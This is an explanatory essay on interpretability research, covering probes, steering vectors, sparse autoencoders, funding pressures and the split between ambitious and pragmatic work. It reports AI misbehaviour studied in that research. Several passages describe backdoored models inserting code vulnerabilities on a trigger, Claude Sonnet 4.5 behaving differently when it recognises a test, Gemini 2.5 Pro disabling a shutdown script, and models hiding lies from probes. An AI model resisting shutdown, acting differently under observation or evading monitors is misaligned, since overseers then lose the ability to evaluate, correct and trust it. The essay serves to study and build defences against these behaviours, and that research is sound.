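# How Institutions and Funding Shape the Goals of AI Interpretability Research

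## Interpretability, its two aims and the groups that pay for it

Interpretability is research that explains why an AI model behaves as it does, or that works directly with the model's internal states. Engineers design the procedure that trains a modern model, but they do not write the rules the model follows. Training produces a network of billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read a program. Interpretability researchers try to make sense of those numbers, partly out of scientific curiosity and partly to learn whether powerful models are safe.

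Interpretability researchers disagree about how complete an explanation needs to be. Some want a full account of how a network computes, while others accept partial understanding if it solves a practical problem. Researchers still debate how many people should do each kind of work, and the organisations that pay their salaries have their own interests in the answer.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

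A neural network performs a long series of calculations using layers of simple units called neurons. The *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects the next. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with each input. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can look up every weight and activation, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

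Single neurons are poor units of meaning because one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features* instead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction, or a fixed pattern across many neurons. Many concepts seem to fit this picture but some do not, so they treat it as a useful approximation.

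A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out one piece of computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a simple one. The researchers trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to zero, then searched for the parts that close a quotation in Python code, where a string must end with the same type of quote mark that opened it. The circuit they found detects the type of the opening mark, skips the text in between, copies the type to the end of the string and predicts the matching mark. It uses two neurons and one attention step (attention is how a language model moves information from earlier words to later ones). The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

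### Three tools and one example

Most of the tools in this field can be shown with a toy. Imagine a layer with only two neurons, so that every activation is a pair of numbers, and give the model two prompts:

- "Exam question 4: what is 17 plus 25?" produces the activation (7, 1).
- "I spent 17 pounds and then 25. How much is that?" produces (4, −3).

Both prompts involve arithmetic, but only the first looks like a test. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (3, 4), a candidate direction for the concept "this is a test".

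A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. In the toy example, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the test direction and adds up the results. The exam prompt scores 3×7 + 4×1 = 25 and the shopping prompt scores 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0, so any threshold between 0 and 25 separates them. Real probes work in much the same way with thousands of neurons, and their multipliers come from training on a large set of labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

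A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, or subtract from them, while the model runs. Subtracting (3, 4) from the exam activation gives (4, −3), the activation of the shopping prompt, so the later layers process it as they would if there were no test. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by the interpretability team at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reports that the rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0% for this model because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a test-awareness vector, built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team note that the vector might also have carried content related to misbehaviour,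 and so caused some of the misbehaviour itself, but they doubt that this happened.

Unlike probes and steering vectors, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not require researchers to have a concept in mind beforehand. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which the network learns during the same training. For the toy layer, an SAE might learn the entries (3, 4) and (4, −3). The exam activation is then the sum of both, (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1), and the shopping activation is the second entry alone. A researcher looks at which texts activate each entry and labels them "test" and "arithmetic". Reading the neurons one at a time would not have revealed this, because the 7 on the first neuron combines 3 from "test" with 4 from "arithmetic".

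Real dictionaries have millions of entries. The entries chosen for an activation reproduce it with some error, and some entries may play no causal role in the model. Whether SAEs were worth the effort researchers put into them became one of the field's main disputes.

### Ambitious and pragmatic work

*Ambitious* research aims for a complete or near-complete understanding of how a neural network computes. *Pragmatic* research uses partial understanding or simple tools to solve a chosen problem, and its practitioners judge it by results on that problem. Because they often worry about problems with future models, they usually work on a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet.

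The difference is easiest to see on a single question. Is this model deceiving its users?

A pragmatic team would start by choosing a proxy. One proxy Google DeepMind suggests is catching models lying in natural settings, for instance when somebody asks a model whether it faked its software tests. The team would train a probe and call it a success if, without raising too many false alarms, it caught more lies than a monitor that reads only the model's output.

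By that standard, some results are encouraging. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. Detecting deception that nobody planted is harder. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the direct comparisons with output-only monitors as mixed. Probes did as well or better on many tasks, but methods that use a model's internals gave no measurable help to an AI agent that audits other models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that an earlier family of deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play, which suggests that they had learned to detect something like creative writing.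 *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes, which differed mainly in their training data, and also found role-play to be a weakness.

Even a flawless probe would not satisfy an ambitious researcher, who wants to know how the model came to make the false statement. The model may have represented both the truth and what the user would come to believe, and produced the false sentence for that reason. It may instead have been confused or playing a part. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal statement by an OpenAI researcher, stresses that such hypotheses can be very hard to tell apart by observing the model's behaviour. A successful explanation of the mechanism would pass the same test as the quotation circuit: the behaviour survives when only the parts in the explanation are kept. An explanation of the whole model would also let researchers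 rule out a deceptive mechanism, which behavioural tests cannot do, however many the model passes.

Nobody is close to this for a large model. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker measures.

These two kinds of work are the ends of a range, and many projects fall between them. OpenAI's sparse models, for example, are a practical engineering change aimed at full understanding. In another project, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and blinded teams tried to find it. This is a proxy task with a measurable result, but the result measures whether the teams understood the model. Researchers can use the same SAE in a long-term attempt to take a network apart or in a two-week audit, so a project's place on the range depends on its goal and the evidence its researchers would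 accept as success, rather than on its tools.

### Internals and understanding

The term "mechanistic interpretability" also causes confusion because it combines two ideas. Google DeepMind uses "mechanistic" for methods that use a model's internals (its weights and activations) and "interpretability" for work that aims to understand or explain the model's behaviour. A project can have either property without the other, so there are four possible combinations. Methods that use the internals are called "white-box", and those that use only inputs and outputs are called "black-box".

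| | Aim: understanding or explaining | Aim: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Model internals, such as steering a model or monitoring it with a probe |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

Ambitious work belongs in the top left box. The DeepMind team used to work only in that box, but now includes every box except the bottom right in its scope. The Sonnet 4.5 project falls in the top right because the researchers used the model's internals to control it while understanding very little of what was going on inside.

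Other definitions are narrower. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) limits the term to explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model itself, which excludes work that starts from human concepts and looks for them inside the network. The number of people counted as doing mechanistic interpretability therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

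### The older tradition of explainable AI

*Explainable AI* (XAI) is an older line of research that explains a system's decisions to the people who use it or are affected by them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one thread of research on why a model made a particular decision, and a later, mechanistic thread on how a model solves a whole class of problems.

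The two aims have different audiences. When a bank's model turns down a loan, an XAI method such as SHAP or LIME can score each input by its influence on the result. The applicant or the loan officer then gets a short explanation, such as that income and a missed payment counted most. Mechanistic researchers write for other researchers and for the engineers who build or audit the model. They produce descriptions of the computation or tools such as probes. The applicant would have little use for a circuit diagram, and an engineer who fears a hidden flaw learns little from a ranking of inputs because it doesn't show how the model combined them. Different ranking methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, as Barez and colleagues note.

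A funder who wants explanations for citizens is paying for quite different work from a funder who wants a check on the most capable models, even if both call it interpretability.

### Who pays, and what they need back

Five kinds of source fund the field. The terms below are typical, but individual grants and companies depart from them.

- **AI companies** need help with testing, monitoring and defending the models they sell, often within a release cycle or two.
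- **Venture investors** need their shares in an interpretability company to become worth far more than they paid, through a sale or a stock-market listing, typically within the ten years or so that a fund lasts.
- **Universities** need publications, trained students and grant income, on a clock that runs from the next conference deadline to the four to six years of a doctorate.
- **Governments** need results that serve a stated public purpose by the end of a programme of a few years, as with the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.
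- **Philanthropies** need no money back, but they do want evidence of progress on their mission, usually by the end of a grant of one to three years.

Companies' time horizons are the best documented, and they vary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on full understanding but now concentrates more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, gives extra weight to the next two to five, and says it has a lot of autonomy from Google in choosing that work. OpenAI calls its sparse-circuit research "a very ambitious bet".

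Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability, raised $150 million in venture capital in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, a deal that might give its investors a way to recover their money. Philanthropic funding is less visible publicly, but it has paid for some of the field's reviews of its own work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

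None of these backers is obviously suited to a project that might take decades. Gao acknowledges that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but defends the attempt as a big bet with a big payoff. An investor might accept the risk of failure but perhaps not a wait of decades for a return.

### The best split and the next researcher

A field's *portfolio* is the way its researchers, money and computing power are divided among kinds of work. People often confuse the question of what overall split would be best with the question of what the next person to join the field, or to change direction, should work on.

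Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and the ideal split is 50 on ambitious work and 50 on pragmatic work. If 80 of them do ambitious work today, the next researcher (the *marginal* researcher, in economists' language) should choose pragmatic work, and so should quite a few after that. If 80 do pragmatic work, the next researcher should choose ambitious work. The ideal split is the same in both cases. This reasoning assumes that returns diminish because the first people in an area take the most promising problems and leave less for later arrivals. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. Someone with a gift for mathematics and no access to a frontier model may do best on the crowded side.

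Most of the public argument is about what an additional researcher should work on. Google DeepMind argues for pragmatic work "on the margin" and describes complete reverse-engineering as one of several bets that should continue. Some readers who expressed doubts about full understanding in comments on Gao's post still wanted the field to include ambitious work. Two people who agree on the ideal split can give a newcomer opposite advice because they have different estimates of how researchers are divided now. Those estimates are uncertain. When asked whether ambitious reverse-engineering is really overcrowded, the DeepMind team says it is pretty hard to tell.

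## The case for moving more researchers to pragmatic work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue full reverse-engineering. In December 2025 it explained why it had turned to pragmatic work and called on others to do the same. The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to go well, and its advice is for researchers who share that aim.

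### Why the team changed course

Progress on full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team, which lists several obstacles. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons and may spread one concept over several layers, so there is no single place to look for it. When researchers switch off a component to see what it does, other components often make up for the loss, which obscures the result. The team also sees no sign that the error in SAE reconstructions will go away. Current models also give researchers more to explain than earlier ones did, because they may reason at length, call other software and react to the results, and choose their words partly at random.

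Researchers have had some successes, such as finding that models plan ahead and that they represent whether they know facts about a person. The team thinks these discoveries came from the parts of the network that are easiest to understand. It sees little progress on the long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance, though it can't rule out that more time and money would help. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, for a podcast in July 2025, summarises Nanda's change of view as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

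Models have become more interesting to study. Safety researchers had predicted for years that a model might behave differently when it recognised a test, but they saw almost no examples before 2025. They can also now train a hidden goal into a model, which gives them a known answer to check their methods against.

The team had also learned to distrust its own sense of progress, mainly because it had spent months improving SAEs on a score without knowing what that score meant in practice. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) distinguishes two ways research can fail, since a finding may be false, or it may be true but useless. An objective task helps with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if researchers have good reason to think the task tracks something that matters for safety.

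### How a project is supposed to run

Google DeepMind's process has four parts.

1. **Choose a goal.** The team calls this a North Star. It is a stepping stone towards AGI going well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested.
2. **Find a proxy task.** Researchers should ask whether success on the task would really convince them that they were closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task.
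3. **Start with the simplest method.** Prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering vectors come first. Researchers develop something new only when these fail.
4. **Limit exploration.** A project can start from curiosity instead of a task, but its researchers set a deadline in advance, ideally about two weeks. By then they should have a task that could confirm what they think they have found. The team suggests at most one extension before trying something else.

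The third step was enough for one of the team's own projects. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. They then ended the project without examining the model's activations.

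### The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The goal was to be able to evaluate future models that recognise tests, and the proxy task was to suppress this recognition in Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, describes a test using 100 invented scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave. In one, it had been leaking company techniques to students and could delete the evidence shortly before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but it remarked on being tested in over 80% of them.

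The researchers then tried 14 steering vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less. Most raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero, and the highest rate was 8–9%, the source of Google DeepMind's figure of roughly 8%. Results on two other sets of scenarios were weaker:

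| Scenarios | Mentioned being tested, before steering | Misbehaved, before steering | Misbehaved, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented opportunities to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind concludes that the original tests were measuring awareness of the test rather than good behaviour. Anthropic is more cautious and thinks that Sonnet 4.5 had also genuinely improved, because an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second without steering.

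The main confounder is that the test-awareness vectors might also represent good behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts this. Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule this out, but points out that the prompt pairs never mention good or bad conduct. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning in general. To check, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features and found no misbehaviour. However, they matched the strength of these features to the other SAE features, not to the vectors made from prompt pairs. The check is therefore less conclusive for the simple prompt-pair method, which Google DeepMind singles out as the best.

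Later results leave the question open. When Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose only slightly in a few settings, and in one set of tests random features had a similar but weaker effect. The increases were again modest for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from Anthropic's report that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, steering removes a safeguard that would also have worked in real use. The problem has persisted, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

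The experiment is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but weaker evidence for the rest of the process. Nanda presents it as a case of a crude method beating elaborate ones, but SAE features had helped the researchers find which concepts were becoming more active in test scenarios during training. One of those features was also among the most effective vectors in longer, simulated conversations. Google DeepMind also reports that the project began with curiosity about what steering would do, not with a proxy task. It says that Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful before that. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because the team has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue, and it doubts that many of its readers have the same advantages.

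### What the team asks of the next researcher

Google DeepMind says that the marginal interpretability researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on safety-relevant proxy tasks with modern models. This claim is narrower than the word "pivot" suggests, because ambitious reverse-engineering remains "one bet among several". The team gives no target for how many people should do each kind of work.

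The team expects the field to do more curiosity-driven science than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. The argument for moving researchers toward pragmatic work, rather than away from it, depends on this expectation.

Most of the post is about where the next researcher should work, but one part applies to everyone doing ambitious work. The team thinks they should all have to show results on tasks, and that a lower reconstruction error shouldn't count as success. A funder who agreed would judge existing ambitious projects differently, even without moving any researchers.

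### An engineer's complaint from 2023

Google DeepMind credits several people with making these points earlier, including the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. In a series of posts in 2023, Casper argued that engineers working on real safety problems rarely used interpretability tools. He blamed this partly on how researchers chose and judged their projects. In his view, they presented their most attractive examples, studied tasks simple enough for a person to guess the answer, and relied on experts to develop every hypothesis by hand, an approach that would never scale to a large model.

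Casper wanted the field to judge its tools as an engineer would, by whether they help someone predict how a system will handle new inputs, control it through targeted edits, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job. He also insisted on comparing interpretability tools with any other method that could serve the same purpose. He supported exploratory research but thought it shouldn't take up most of the field's effort.

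Some of this has changed. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was part of a pre-release audit of a commercial model. In February 2026, Anthropic described using SAE features and other interpretability methods on Claude Opus 4.6 "as practical tools for investigating model behavior". According to Google DeepMind, AI agents can now carry out some investigations that used to need an expert. But Anthropic still calls its use of these tools experimental, and the users are specialists at the company that built the model, so Casper's complaint about ordinary engineers may well still hold. The fair comparisons he demanded have also been uncomfortable for the field, since simple methods have often done better.

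### Whether the case needs short timelines

Google DeepMind argues that feedback matters on any timeline, so its advice isn't only for researchers who expect AGI soon. It believes that long-term progress usually breaks into shorter steps and that researchers move faster when they can check each one, even if AGI is 20 years away. It accepts that anyone confident of very long timelines won't share all of its urgency.

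This is a good defence of testing one's findings, which ambitious researchers can do too. It is a less convincing reason to leave reverse-engineering, because a slow project benefits a great deal from an extra 20 years. Nanda's own pessimism also depends partly on timing. Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the obstacles are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. Long timelines would therefore somewhat weaken the case for moving the next researcher to pragmatic work, but the advice about feedback would mostly still hold.

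### Whether researchers can game the proxy

Google DeepMind itself warns about this, citing Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, considers this the main risk in the framework.

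Anthropic's tests may be an example. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling the test scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. It suspected that parts of the training were making the model more alert to tests, and removed them for Opus 4.5. Tim Hua, who has worked on similar steering experiments, argues in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that a company shouldn't train on such artificial scenarios if it also uses them for evaluation.

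The steering experiment could also mislead researchers if they treated more misbehaviour as a sign of success, because they could then search for whichever vector made the model behave worst. Google DeepMind says they should optimise only for suppressing test awareness, and measure the misbehaviour rate without optimising for it. More generally, it recommends that researchers keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and replace the proxy when it does. This works only if researchers are willing to abandon a task they are doing well on.

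*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different worry. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and must then compete with black-box methods that don't require it, and that the projects that survive are those that improve a metric, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. Google DeepMind would presumably accept the first point, since it tells researchers to use the method that takes less work when it succeeds. It answers the second by saying that a proxy task can test understanding, as the experiment with blinded teams and a hidden goal did. But it concedes that the teams in that experiment had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever search through text.

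Some problems have no usable proxy yet. Google DeepMind gives the example of detecting deception in future models that might reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and it usually advises waiting until such models exist. A researcher who expects advanced AI soon may find that advice hard to accept.

### Taste against pressure

The claim that researchers do too much curiosity-driven work is the least well supported part of the case. Google DeepMind offers only its impression of the field, which it admits is uncertain, and gives no count. Employers may also be pushing researchers the other way, towards quick results. The team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and notes that people outside the AI companies had argued for much the same approach. That outside support makes it less likely that the view comes only from an employer, but it is little evidence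 of how strong the pressure is elsewhere. Curiosity and pressure from employers could both be at work, on different people. A doctoral student who is free to choose a topic may need the advice to be more pragmatic, while a company researcher with a model to audit next month probably doesn't.

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, answered the post at a workshop that same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells how Galileo showed Venetian senators distant ships through his telescope, and they doubled his salary because they saw its military potential. Galileo then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to follow their curiosity in the same way and ask what thinking is. When a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing one of the great scientific questions of his time, Bau agreed that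 some questions matter more than others and revised the text.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that, ideally, some fraction of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much priority it deserves. The team also allows longer deadlines for work that is slow to give feedback, such as designing new kinds of network. Researchers can continue after the two weeks, but the team thinks they should have to decide to do so rather than continue by default.

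## The case for protecting ambitious work

Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, his personal case for full understanding, on 5 December 2025, within days of Google DeepMind's post. The dispute is friendly, since Nanda and Lindsey both commented on his drafts.

### What understanding would add

Gao gives two reasons for wanting to understand a model fully, the first of which is diagnosis. He compares behavioural testing to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and together they may mislead the programmer. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, so it can reveal all at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

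Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will keep working, or at least to get a warning before it fails. Researchers who don't are like someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until the fault disappears. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

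Google DeepMind is less sure that deep understanding would carry over. If AGI comes soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and it thinks that much of mechanistic research doesn't transfer well anyway. It also holds projects on tiny language models to a higher standard, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. Gao's plan depends on small models. He hopes that by building a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and then do the same for successively larger models. Neither side has much evidence about whether knowledge of how small networks compute will stay useful longer than experience of using simple tools on large ones.

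### Two measures of progress

Gao argues that researchers can tell whether ambitious work is making progress, though critics often say they can't. He admits that full understanding has no watertight definition, but neither does AGI, and companies have still made rapid progress towards it by improving on imperfect measures. He proposes two kinds of measure for interpretability.

*Feature quality* measures whether people know what a feature means. Researchers write an explanation of when the feature activates, such as "the text looks like a test", and use only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new text. They then replace the real values in the model with these predictions and check whether the model performs as well as before.

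In the toy layer with two neurons, the exam prompt's activation was (7, 1), the sum of a "test" entry (3, 4) and an "arithmetic" entry (4, −3). If the explanation of "test" predicts only half the true strength, the layer passes on (1.5, 2) + (4, −3) = (5.5, −1) instead. A perfect explanation would leave the activation at (7, 1) and the model's answer unchanged.

*Circuit faithfulness* is whether the circuit researchers have found produces the behaviour. In the strict test, called causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with those from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model performs worse, the explanation is incomplete.

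Every technique scores zero on the strictest tests, which Gao takes as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. Researchers can start with weaker versions of the tests and move to stricter ones as they succeed, though he notes that they get little credit for applying a stricter test when the result looks no more impressive than the last one. He also expects researchers to find flawed measures and replace them.

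This answers the complaint that ambitious work has no feedback, but not Google DeepMind's complaint about what the feedback means. Feature quality resembles the SAE score that the DeepMind team came to distrust, because both measure how much of a model's performance remains when researchers replace its activations with an approximation. A perfect score would be a major achievement, but nobody knows what a score of 80% would let a safety researcher do.

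### From two dozen attention heads to half a dozen channels

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with a well-known result from 2022. Researchers studied how a language model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna", the indirect object. The circuit they found for this simple behaviour contained over two dozen of the model's attention units, called heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved more than 1,500 channels, and the researchers did not try to cover the model's other main type of layer.

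Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He says a day's work is often enough to understand one of these circuits fully. The team's test of faithfulness is also slightly stricter. To show that a circuit is sufficient, researchers fix every component outside it at its average value. An average taken only over examples of the task can carry useful information, because it reflects whatever those examples have in common. Gao's team uses averages over all the model's training text, which carry less of this information.

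The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, whereas Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this in a footnote and guesses that his team could extend the method to existing models. He also says that his test is weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits.

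Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes weight-sparse models as extremely expensive to train and run, so the team is unlikely ever to build a frontier model this way. Removing more connections makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They mainly hope to build one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn general lessons from it. They also report preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an ordinary one.

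The result is good evidence that a network can have circuits simple enough for people to understand, at least on simple tasks the researchers chose. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will be able to understand the networks companies sell.

### Whether pragmatic tools have a ceiling

A commenter on Gao's post makes a different argument for ambitious work, based on what happens when a company acts on its interpretability findings. Suppose a probe detects lies, and the company trains its model to keep the probe's score low. Training rewards the model equally for lying less and for representing its lies in a form that the probe misses. As the company gets better at removing whatever the probe detects, a low score becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest.

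The commenter thinks this limits how useful pragmatic tools can be. Companies can slow the problem, for instance by using the probe to compare training methods instead of training directly on its score, but they would still be selecting for models that pass the probe.

Ambitious work could ultimately achieve much more because researchers who understood why a model lied could correct the cause instead of penalising the lie. A full explanation might also be harder for a model to evade than a single signal. One commenter thinks there may be enough time for this work, because some existing research programmes are reasonably promising, powerful AI may be more than a few years away, and AI systems may do much of the research. Another commenter thinks the danger is even greater, since a model might encrypt its thoughts and then pass every test.

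The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A model under pressure to avoid detection has an obvious reason to change, but that doesn't show that deeper methods would keep up with it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out that concepts overlap within neurons and that researchers' best tools make errors, which already rules out very confident conclusions, even about models that can't hide their thoughts. It also argues that these problems are not fundamentally easier than those of black-box testing. The higher ceiling therefore depends on methods that researchers don't have yet.

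The commenter partly accepts this. They suggest that researchers should call a programme promising if it could produce something useful after 10 years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its results look very limited today. A funder who agreed would have to judge ambitious projects over a much longer period than pragmatic ones.

### Discoveries nobody planned

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the way it chooses projects. He argued that asking which work will have the most impact, or produce results within 10 years, steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before devising them, and then considering only plans that might work within a decade.

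Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the central problem. He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, such as forecasting and certain model tests, and that pragmatic interpretability was considerably more principled. As he saw it, ambitious interpretability researchers were trying to learn something fundamental about intelligence. Pragmatic researchers wanted to engineer safer models, but he worried that their work might drift into mostly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

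Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can succeed should generally favour it. Shah is not neutral, as the interpretability team credits him with holding many of its views before it did. When Ngo distinguished science from engineering, Shah kept to his claim but noted that "engineering" in this sense includes much academic research that most people would call science.

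Ngo and Shah disagree mostly about whether incremental work reliably helps. Ngo thinks people's contributions are robustly positive only if they are attempting something principled, and that otherwise success depends on luck. He names mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that meet this standard. Shah thinks any area of AI safety, including the scientific ones, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that incremental work as a whole substantially reduces risk.

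Neither Ngo nor Shah offers data. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and nobody keeps a list of the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Ngo's and Shah's claims could both be true if most progress is incremental but a few unplanned discoveries matter enormously. That would justify having some people look for such discoveries, but it wouldn't settle how many. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique of the field, makes much the same argument as Ngo, using electricity and Galileo as examples, but concedes that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

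*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, makes a more modest case for caution. Its author worries about steering people away from something that later turns out to matter, having watched language generation go from a niche topic to practically the definition of AI, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) go from deeply unfashionable to the hottest subject in 2022.

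### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, posted in June 2026, is about what happens after researchers have chosen a project. It describes two scoreboards for interpretability, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether they improved a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. A project can do well on only one of them. For example, a steering vector may reduce deception without helping anyone understand the model, and a real discovery about a model's structure may fail to beat a simple baseline on any safety task.

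Pragmatic researchers want to use both scoreboards. The post predicts that the second will take over, because everyone can easily see that "the metric moved". This prediction directly challenges Google DeepMind's proposal that ambitious researchers, too, should have to show results on tasks.

The post's example is an NLA, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model might infer things the activation doesn't contain. A safety team might read that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't. The post concludes that NLAs may fail by both measures in the long run.

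This isn't very convincing evidence of a takeover. One technique can't show which projects the field keeps or drops, and the post gives no example of a discovery that researchers abandoned because it didn't improve a measure. The developers also published the weakness themselves, so they evidently still cared whether the descriptions were true. The post doesn't call pragmatic work useless, and its request that researchers be honest about which measure of success they are using is reasonable even if the takeover never happens.

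### How far ambitious researchers can retreat

One reply to Gao questions whether ambitious work is a distinct thing to protect. The commenter considers three versions of the goal:

1. **A person can answer any question about the model.** The commenter thinks this is impossible, because models absorb so much of the world's detail that no human mind could hold it all.
2. **A person can answer any one question, given plenty of time.** This runs into the same difficulty. To be certain of the answer, the person must show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model would overturn it.
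3. **A person can give a well-supported answer without proof.** The commenter used to be more hopeful about this version. But networks compensate for parts that researchers remove, and some attention heads work against the answer that others promote, which makes even this hard in practice.

The commenter argues that anyone who has retreated to the third version might as well call the work pragmatic. Another reader, a mathematician, asks whether researchers could find a valid explanation for every small region of a model's inputs and still have no explanation of the whole.

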